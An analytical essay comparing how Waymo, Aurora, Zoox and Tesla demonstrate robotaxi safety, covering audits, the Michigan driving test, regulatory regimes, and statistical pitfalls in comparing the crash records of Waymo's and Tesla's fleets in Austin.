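NIEON is a demanding benchmark. When the model replaced the responding driver in reconstructions of real fatal crashes, it prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk. But the test covers only conflicts that somebody else starts, so Waymo has to use other methods to catch mistakes such as a taxi driving into a closed freeway lane. The test also excludes sensor failures and does not estimate the risk that a car behind will hit a taxi that has just braked hard.

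### What Aurora, Zoox and Tesla have published

Aurora's top claim is that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Aurora divides this into five claims: that the vehicle drives safely in normal operation, that it remains safe when something breaks, that the company corrects the safety problems it finds, that the vehicle copes with misuse and unavoidable events, and that the company itself is trustworthy. The published version has four levels of claims but, as Loba and colleagues note, no evidence, so it works as a checklist of what Aurora thinks it must prove.

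Zoox published its framework in August 2026, when it began charging passengers in Las Vegas. Its taxi has no steering wheel, so Zoox could not first drive it for millions of miles with a person ready to take over, and relied more on simulation and analysis. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) reports that Zoox combines the risks from hardware, software and operations into one figure and compares it with human crash data for similar roads.

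Waymo's specialists consider a complete numerical total of this kind unachievable at present, and use judgement to combine their twelve results. Zoox's single figure is easier to check against later events, but it can include a guess about a rare hazard alongside well-measured ones without showing which is which. Zoox says that 3 million miles have given it high confidence in its predictions. That mileage is enough to test a prediction about injuries but, like Tesla's similar driverless mileage, is almost no test of a prediction about deaths.

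Tesla has made public much more about how it improves its software than about how it decides to remove the driver. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI*, describe how Tesla finds errors in new networks by running them in customers' cars without letting them control the car. They write that giving a network control requires a safety argument, and that Tesla had given no information about one.

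Tesla's fullest public argument is its application for European approval of FSD (Supervised). It reports crash rates and more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities. Each test is a single encounter with something like a roundabout or a crosswalk. The system passed over 99% of them, and Tesla counted no safety-critical events. By the zero-event rule, the rate of such events could still be as high as one in 77,000 encounters. A city taxi may have several encounters a mile, so the rate per mile could be several times higher.

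The argument also does not automatically apply to a driverless taxi, because it relies on the driver's ability to take over as part of the design. Tesla therefore needs other evidence for driverless taxis. Its October report provides some, but only from the period after the company removed the drivers.

### What did the auditors check?

Waymo and Aurora have both paid for outside reviews. In 2025 TÜV SÜD examined how Waymo writes and maintains its safety case. Waymo (2025) says the auditors read its policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the process met an international standard and an industry group's best practice. In a separate audit of Waymo's remote assistance, the auditors also spent several days watching the staff at work.

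As Waymo describes them, neither audit included a driving test or a recalculation of predicted crash rates. Waymo announced the results in November 2025, the same month it was correcting the school-bus fault. An auditor can correctly find that a company follows its process even when software that went through that process is faulty.

Aurora's review went further into the evidence. Edge Case, a safety consultancy, spent three months in early 2026 checking the structure of the whole safety case and a sample of claims that it chose. It reported that "hard facts" supported the sampled claims, but didn't give the sample size or mention any weakness in its announcement. Sampling can easily miss problems. If one claim in 20 lacked proper support, a random sample of 20 would include none of the unsupported claims about 36% of the time.

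Aurora hired Edge Case, and Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says he had no influence on the report. Even so, a reviewer chosen and paid by a regulator would be more convincing.

### The Michigan test

An independent driving test would instead measure how the car behaves. In October 2026 Liu and colleagues published results from one they had developed at the University of Michigan. They can run it without knowing anything about the car's software.

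The first part resembles a driving-licence test. It covers 14 skills, including responding to a car that cuts in, turning left across traffic and stopping for a pedestrian. Each skill has between 33 and 99 cases. The researchers graded the cases by how hard the car must brake to avoid a crash, compared with how hard human drivers brake in recorded traffic. They left out cases that need almost no reaction and cases where a collision is unavoidable. Every case runs three times, and the car fails the skill if it collides in any run.

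They ran the full test in simulation on Autoware, a free, open-source driving system. Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it hit one in 79% of runs in which the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. It also failed unprotected left turns, although it collided in under 3% of those runs. The researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so its poor result came from its decisions rather than from detection errors.

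The second part estimates a crash rate by sending the car round a simulated town. Crashes are so rare in normal traffic that the researchers make the other drivers behave dangerously more often, then correct for it. If drivers run a red light once in 10,000 crossings and the simulator makes them do so once in ten, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is accurate only if the simulated drivers otherwise behave like real ones.

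Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, compared with once every 333,000 miles for human drivers in the Michigan data. Unrecorded human crashes could explain only a tiny part of this thousandfold gap. The test also revealed a fault nobody had been looking for. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular moment, Autoware changed its path and got stuck. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

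The results provide almost no evidence about the commercial programmes. Liu and colleagues tested no robotaxis, but they ran a Tesla with FSD version 12.5.5 through ten cases on a track, using a dummy car and a dummy child, and it passed all ten. A car that failed one such case in four would still pass all ten about 6% of the time, and Tesla has since released much newer versions.

Anyone can buy a Tesla and test it on a track, but Waymo would have to lend the tester a car. The crash-rate test requires even more cooperation from the developer, because the tester has to connect the driving system to simulated traffic. A regulator could make that cooperation a condition of a permit.

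### Could a company train for the test?

If the 14 skills became an official test, a developer could generate thousands of practice cases for each. Training on these would bring some real improvement, since cars do cut in and children do run into the road. But a network can become very good at the practised scenes without improving much elsewhere. A driving examiner assumes that someone who can turn left at one junction can do it at others, which is a much less safe assumption about a neural network.

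The Michigan researchers randomise the traffic on every simulated lap, which prevents a car from memorising the right moves. But their simulator is open-source, so a company could train its software in the same simulated town. Testers could reduce this problem by keeping some streets and cases secret and choosing them only after the company has submitted its software.

A system can also pass a black-box test by being too cautious. Autoware passed the cut-in test partly by overreacting in about four-fifths of the runs. Liu and colleagues therefore record how cautious the car is as well as whether it crashes.

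### Evidence or a declaration?

Governments differ in how much proof they examine before a driverless car carries passengers.

| Place | What the company must show | What the authority relies on |
|---|---|---|
| California | No unreasonable risk | Test miles and a safety case, which the state evaluates |
| Texas | A Level 4 system | The company's own certification |
| US federal government | A vehicle that meets equipment standards | The company's own certification, with recalls afterwards |
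| EU, and countries applying UN Regulation 157 | No unreasonable risk, judged against human driving | Documents and tests, before approval |
| UK | Safety at least equal to careful and competent drivers | Evidence submitted for authorisation |
| China | Safe operation in the approved area | A company declaration and an outside test report, which city authorities check |

California's April 2026 rules, which also ended disengagement reports, require a company to test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for commercial service. The minimum at each testing stage is 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The light-vehicle minimum is small, since Waymo's fleet drives that far in about two hours. A system that completed those miles without injuring anyone could still have a rate of 60 injury crashes per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's human benchmark.

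The decision depends mainly on the safety case, which must cover at least 14 areas. The DMV evaluates it and may bring in outside experts. But the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", as a lawyers' analysis from Inside Global Tech points out, so the DMV has wide discretion. Companies also need new approval for seven kinds of change, including a change in the days they operate.

The federal government has no performance standard for automated driving. For years NHTSA has invited companies to submit voluntary safety self-assessments, but the agency does not approve them. Zoox needed a federal exemption because its taxi lacks the human controls that vehicle standards require. A company that keeps those controls does not need this exemption, regardless of how well its software drives.

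In Europe, an authority must approve a vehicle type before it can be sold. UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, and a 2022 EU regulation covers fully automated vehicles. Both use human driving as the baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), but only the EU rule ties the comparison to the system's ODD. The UN's broader regulation on automated driving systems was due for adoption in June 2026. The draft would require a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, driving tests and reports from cars in service.

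Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. A company must satisfy the government that its vehicle can drive safely and legally without supervision. The government planned to start the full scheme in late 2027 and to issue permits for pilot services before then.

Under China's national trial rules of 2021, a company declares that its vehicle is safe and attaches a test report from an outside body. The local authorities confirm the declaration before testing begins. Cities also run their own permit schemes, so a company approved in Wuhan needs separate approval in Beijing.

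### How safe is safe enough?

The choice of benchmark can decide whether a system counts as ready. Suppose average drivers have 3.8 injury crashes per million miles and careful drivers have 1.9. A system with 2.5 is safer than the average driver but would fail a "careful and competent" standard. Because drunk and distracted drivers raise the average, a company could deploy a car that beats it but drives worse than most sober adults.

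In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety*, written with the law professor William Widen, Philip Koopman objects to relying on any average alone and brings legal and ethical considerations into the decision. An average can conceal a transfer of risk. If a new fleet cut total deaths from 100 to 50 but pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 30, passengers would gain at the expense of people who never chose to use the cars. A good average also doesn't excuse negligence, just as a human driver who passes a stopped school bus can't avoid a fine by pointing to years without a crash.

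Waymo's record is good evidence against the first objection, since its reduction in injury crashes is even larger for crashes with pedestrians than it is overall. The second objection is harder to answer with crash data, because most illegal passes of a school bus hurt nobody.

A regulator could require a low crash rate and set separate limits for dangerous behaviour, such as the share of stopped school buses that a fleet passes illegally. A limit of zero would probably keep every system off the road, and human drivers would fail it too. Waymo sets internal targets for obeying road rules but does not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether one illegal pass in a thousand would have blocked a release.

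## Do the programmes differ in capability or in assumptions?

A regulator can set limits for each company, but comparing companies is harder. A company's recorded failure rate depends on both how well its system drives and where the company deploys it, so a better system can have a higher failure rate if it drives in more difficult places.

### How road choice can reverse a comparison

Suppose company A's system fails once per million miles on easy roads and ten times per million on hard ones. Company B's system fails twice and 20 times, so A's is twice as good on both. Each company's overall failure rate is the average of its rates on the two kinds of road, weighted by how much it drives on each. If A does 80% of its driving on hard roads and B only 10%, their failures per million miles are

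A: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2

B: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8

Programme B's record looks more than twice as good as programme A's only because B drives on easier roads. Differences in weather, hours or human backup can mislead in the same way.

A fair comparison applies both systems' rates to the same mix of roads. If half the driving were on each kind of road, A would have 5.5 failures per million miles and B would have 11. But this requires a separate failure rate for each kind of road, which nobody can work out from a company's total.

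Even with complete data, there may be no single answer to how much of a gap comes from capability. On B's roads, A's system would fail 1.9 times per million miles instead of B's 3.8, so A's better driving prevents 1.9 failures. On A's roads, B's system would fail 16.4 times instead of A's 8.2, so A's better driving prevents 8.2. Both calculations are correct. In this example, A's system fails half as often as B's on any mix of roads, but the number of failures it prevents depends on the mix.

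Two systems can also have different strengths. If A failed once per million miles on easy roads and 20 times on hard ones, and B failed twice and ten times, A would fail less often overall only where hard roads made up less than about 9% of the miles driven. Waymo has a good record on city streets but has had trouble in freeway construction zones, so one company need not be ahead everywhere.

### Musk's claim about Austin

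Comparing companies within one city removes some of these differences. Austin is the best place to compare Waymo and Tesla, because both have run many taxis there with nobody at the wheel. In October 2026 Elon Musk said of their rivalry there, "It was never a real contest", in response to a chart that showed 438,000 driverless miles for Tesla in the week to 18 October and 406,000 for Waymo. The chart came from the community project Robotaxi Tracker, which takes its mileage from the companies' own reports.

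As Lambert points out, Waymo's figure was its weekly average for April to June, because the company publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends. Tesla's figure was for its latest week and was 30% higher than the week before. Tesla had therefore driven about 337,000 miles in the previous week, fewer than Waymo's average.

Waymo's older figures allow a rough estimate for October. It had driven 6.34 million miles in Austin by the end of September 2025, according to Fortune, and 21.06 million by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo. Excluding the spring quarter, it averaged about 363,000 miles a week between October and March. If its mileage kept growing at the same pace after the spring, Waymo drove about 450,000 miles in the week Musk was celebrating, so the two companies were probably almost level.

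Musk's claim about mileage has probably since come true. By early December Tesla's whole fleet was driving about 230,000 miles a day, or 1.6 million a week. Even if only half of those miles were in Austin, that was about 800,000 a week, probably far more than Waymo drove there.

Almost all of the ten million "autonomous" miles that Kothari reports were probably driverless, though Tesla has not confirmed this. Tesla had driven 3.1 million miles by 18 October, and its daily rates suggest about seven million more by 2 December, for a total of about ten million.

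Mileage is a poor measure of who drives better because it depends on how many cars a company has, how long they run and how many people want rides. The choice of Austin also favoured Tesla, since the city accounted for nearly four-fifths of Tesla's driverless miles in its best week but only about a tenth of Waymo's in the spring. Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the spring, compared with 558,000 in Tesla's best week up to then.

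### How the two services compare in Austin

| | Waymo in Austin | Tesla in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 21.1 million to June 2026 | 438,000 in the week to 18 October 2026 |
| Service area | Larger than Tesla's after an expansion in July 2025 | Extended to two northern suburbs in December 2026 |
| Hours | Around the clock | 6 a.m. to midnight in October 2026; around the clock by mid-November |
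| Fast roads | Freeways until November 2026 | No highways in September 2026 |
| Waiting times | – | Long in July 2025 |
| Injury crashes | 11, or 0.52 per million miles | None to 18 October 2026, by Tesla's count |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment | 5, or 0.24 per million miles | None to 18 October 2026, by Tesla's count |
| Serious-injury crashes | None | None to 18 October 2026, by Tesla's count |

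A dash means the figure is missing. Waymo's crash counts cover up to June 2026 and are its published rates multiplied by its mileage.

The waiting times are old and were mostly due to the small fleet. In July 2025 Tesla had about ten cars in Austin, and a regular rider called for more to shorten the waits (Fortune, 2025). A company with only ten cars would have had long waits even with excellent software.

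The driving covered by Waymo's and Tesla's crash figures is more similar than it looks from their service maps. Waymo took passengers on freeways in Austin when Tesla did not, but Waymo's crash rates exclude freeway miles, so both companies' figures mainly describe driving on ordinary streets. Tesla's expansion into new suburbs could make the figures less comparable. If the streets there are easier than those downtown, Tesla's crash rate will fall even if its software stays the same.

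Tesla's record of no injury crashes is still too short to rank it against Waymo. By mid-October, Tesla had driven 3.1 million miles across all its cities. A fleet with Waymo's injury-crash rate in Austin would have about a one-in-five chance of driving that far without an injury crash.

An earlier comparison in Austin is less favourable to Tesla. Tesla had 14 crashes there up to mid-January 2026, mostly with monitors aboard, or about 17 per million miles. Waymo had reported about 50 incidents in the city by early 2026, according to EVXL. Waymo had already driven 6.34 million miles there by the previous September, so its rate was at most eight per million. Tesla's taxis had at least twice as many reported incidents per mile in the same city. The two companies didn't cover identical streets, but chance would rarely produce a gap this large.

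### The Cybercab's first crashes

Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026. In November, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) described the eight Cybercab crashes in federal data. The four supervised crashes happened in several cities and involved test versions with steering wheels and pedals.

The four driverless crashes, all in Austin, appear to be the slow ones on Loynds's list. In one, a Cybercab hit a pothole at 5 mph. In two others, another driver hit a Cybercab in a car park and someone ran into the back of one in traffic. In the fourth, a Cybercab crossed a pavement and dropped off the kerb at 3 mph. The two crashes in which someone else hit the Cybercab are weak evidence of how well it drives. The pavement crash is more worrying because a pedestrian could have been there, but it did little harm, so a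 comparison limited to injuries would leave it out.

Loynds notes that the Cybercab has no lidar. Lidar would not have stopped another driver from rear-ending it, and nobody outside Tesla knows whether the cameras missed something or the software made a bad decision in the other crashes.

Accounts of the injuries disagree. Loynds reports that a 5 mph crash in Austin caused a minor injury that was treated in hospital, while Webtekno says both injury crashes happened in higher-speed tests with a test driver. If the Austin crash was driverless and happened by mid-October, Tesla would have had two driverless injury crashes under Waymo's counting rule, including the alleged injury in Dallas. The 95% upper limit on Tesla's injury rate would then rise to about two per million miles, still below the rate of 3.25 for human drivers in Austin but almost four times Waymo's rate there.

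The number of crashes also doesn't give a crash rate, because Tesla's published totals combine the Cybercab with the Model Y. Four crashes in six weeks could be a high or low rate, depending on whether the fleet has a handful of cars or several hundred.

### The San Francisco Bay Area

Waymo had driven 82.4 million driverless miles in the Bay Area by June 2026. Tesla's ride service there still has a driver in every car, so the two crash records can't be compared directly.

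Tesla lacks the permits for driverless rides, so the law requires a driver, though the driver's presence may also be a sign of weaker software. EVXL notes that Tesla had logged only 562 autonomous test miles in California since 2016. But at their October pace in Austin, Tesla's taxis would need less than a day to cover the 50,000-mile minimum that California sets for a testing stage.

The mileage requirement therefore doesn't explain why Tesla still keeps drivers in its cars. Tesla may lack the permits because it prefers to expand in states that require less paperwork, which would be a business choice. But California also examines a safety case, so doubts about its own evidence could equally explain why Tesla lacks them.

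### Four checks on a claim

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) describes four mismatches that can undermine a comparison based on operating data. The measured event may not represent the ability in question (construct). The number of opportunities to fail may be missing or may differ (exposure). The conditions may not match those the claim covers (domain). How the data was collected, or who controlled it, may have shaped the result (capture and governance).

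These checks are useful for two similar claims. Waymo says it had 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin than human drivers would have had. Tesla says its driverless taxis had no injuries in 3.1 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had nine injury crashes.

Neither claim shows that the car drives well in every respect. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin many times without hurting anyone. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition that accuses Tesla's taxis of speeding near schools. The petitioner's three videos may show that the taxis sped, but not how often, and the file lists no crashes.

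Injury counts also include crashes caused by other people's mistakes. In one crash reported by EVWire, an SUV in Austin changed lanes, hit another car and then hit a driverless Tesla waiting at a red light. Nobody was hurt, but under Waymo's rule an injury would have counted against Tesla, even though such a crash shows little about how well the system drives.

Waymo's claim about exposure is strong because the company gives its mileage for Austin and has driven enough there to support it. Tesla's is weaker, but its total is consistent with driverless miles alone, even though DoNews lists California, where Tesla's cars have drivers, among the places covered. Motorhead reports that the driverless fleet had driven nearly two million miles by the end of September. At up to 80,000 miles a day, it could easily have driven the rest by 18 October.

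Waymo's claim excludes freeways, and Tesla's excludes the hours between midnight and 6 a.m. Excluding those hours probably makes little difference. If they accounted for a tenth of human drivers' injury crashes and a twentieth of their mileage, leaving them out would reduce the expected number of injury crashes from nine to about 8.5.

Tesla's most serious problem is how crashes are recorded and who controls the count, because its count of zero leaves out the alleged injury in Dallas. Outsiders can check which crashes Waymo included, but Waymo corrects for unreported human crashes with a national estimate that it admits may not fit every city. Without that correction, its 84% reduction in Austin would be about 76%.

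Lin and colleagues discuss the same tension in Waymo's published studies. Only the operator has the detailed mileage data needed for a good comparison, but it also has an interest in the result. They propose openness about methods and independent replication rather than excluding the company's data.

The four checks identify possible errors but not their size, so a claim can have a problem on all four and still be correct. After these corrections, both companies still have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but neither claim compares the two companies. Comparing Tesla's 100% reduction with Waymo's 84% would add a new exposure problem, because Tesla's percentage comes from far fewer miles.

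### Is the gap mainly one of capability?

One argument that Waymo is ahead mainly because its system drives better starts from Tesla's incentives. A safety monitor costs money on every trip, and Musk had promised driverless cars for years. Tesla therefore had strong reasons to remove its monitors as soon as it thought this was safe, and Texas law did not prevent it.

Yet Tesla expanded slowly. Musk forecast 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of 2025, then cut the number to 60, according to Gizmodo. In March 2026 only one Tesla at a time was running there without a safety monitor, in a small part of the service area (Electrek). In late May, when Texas first published registrations, Tesla had 42 automated vehicles in the state and Waymo had 577 (Bloomberg, *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's*, 2026). If neither money nor law explains the delay, the software probably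 does. Musk said the programme was waiting for safety improvements.

Some direct evidence also suggests that the programmes differ in capability. Three weeks after the Austin launch, a Tesla taxi tried to cross a railway line as a locomotive approached, and the safety monitor had to stop the car. One incident isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, but the fleet of about ten cars had driven very little by then. The higher rate of reported contacts in Austin also suggests a difference in capability.

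This evidence strongly supports a capability gap in 2025 and early 2026, but it is weaker support for a large gap now. Electrek argued in December 2025 that Tesla would be about five years behind Waymo even if it removed its monitors within weeks. Five years is the time between the two companies' first driverless services, and Tesla may take a different amount of time to catch up. Nine months after its first driverless rides, Tesla was driving more than half a million driverless miles a week. Growth doesn't prove that a fleet is safe, but nothing in Tesla's injury record so far suggests that its fleet is dangerous.

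If Tesla's taxis matched Waymo's injury rate over tens of millions of miles on similar streets, that would refute the claim that a large capability gap still exists. To refute the claim about 2025, Tesla would have to show that its software was already good enough then to drive without safety monitors, and that it kept them for some other reason.

### Is it mainly caution and business choice?

The rival explanation is that the systems drive about equally well, but the companies differ in how much risk, cost and regulation they will accept. The companies certainly differ greatly in these ways. Musk expects a cheaper car to let Tesla expand faster once its software is good enough, while Waymo pays for more sensors and publishes more evidence.

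Tesla and Zoox took different legal routes to deployment, a difference unrelated to driving skill. Zoox sought a federal exemption for a taxi without human controls, while Tesla itself certified that the Cybercab met all the applicable standards. The regulator began auditing that certification on the day Tesla put the vehicle into service (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The audit will examine how far Tesla relied on its own judgement that some standards did not apply. Tesla could launch without waiting for an exemption, but it accepted a legal risk that Zoox avoided.

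Caution could explain the gap between Tesla and Waymo only if Tesla had held back software that was already as good as Waymo's. The incident at the railway crossing makes that hard to believe for 2025. The companies' software designs are more alike than their supporters suggest, but similar networks can have very different error rates. Musk's remark about waiting for safety improvements doesn't support that explanation either. A company that keeps its monitors because its software makes too many mistakes is being careful, but it is also limited by what the software can do.

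Caution may explain more about individual restrictions. Tesla's Cybercab service at first stopped at 11 p.m. each night, and the company later began running taxis around the clock. Loynds finds the curfew understandable because visibility is worse at night. But Tesla could also have wanted time to charge and clean the cars, or to test night driving before offering it.

What happens after a company lifts a restriction can help show why it existed. If Tesla's taxis fail much more often after midnight than human drivers do at the same hours, the curfew was protecting passengers from a weakness in the system. Otherwise, the curfew was probably a matter of caution or convenience. Waymo's pause in freeway rides was protecting passengers from a weakness, because its trouble in construction zones returned after the rides resumed.

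### Can the two be separated at all?

Capability and assumptions are hard to separate partly because the decision to remove the driver is both a deployment choice and evidence of capability. The company knows far more about its software than outsiders do, and it will face legal claims and bad publicity if the car crashes. Its decision to remove the driver therefore gives outsiders some reason to think the system is good.

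A company's decision to remove the driver is weaker evidence that its system is ready if the company is more willing to take risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders give a system a 50% chance of being ready. A careful company would remove the driver from 90% of ready systems and 5% of unready ones. If it removes the driver, the chance that the system is ready rises to about 95%. A bold company would remove the driver from 90% of ready systems and 45% of unready ones, so the chance rises only to about 67%.

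Early choices also affect what a company can build later. Tesla's supervised cars and Waymo's driverless ones supply different training data, so each company's decision about deployment now affects how well its system drives. We can't use Waymo's current software to judge how the company would have done if it had started by selling driver assistance, because it would have developed different software.

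This argument is persuasive about how the gap arose, but the gap can still be measured today. Passengers choose between complete services, and researchers can compare how often two vehicles fail on the same streets at the same hours without knowing how each was developed. Once everyone agrees on the mix of roads to use for the comparison, there is no need to divide the gap between software and roads.

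Comparing Waymo with Tesla can also test the claim that early choices have lasting effects. The two companies chose different sensors, maps, customers and paths to driverless service. If their vehicles end up failing at about the same rate on each kind of road, those choices will have mattered less than either company says.
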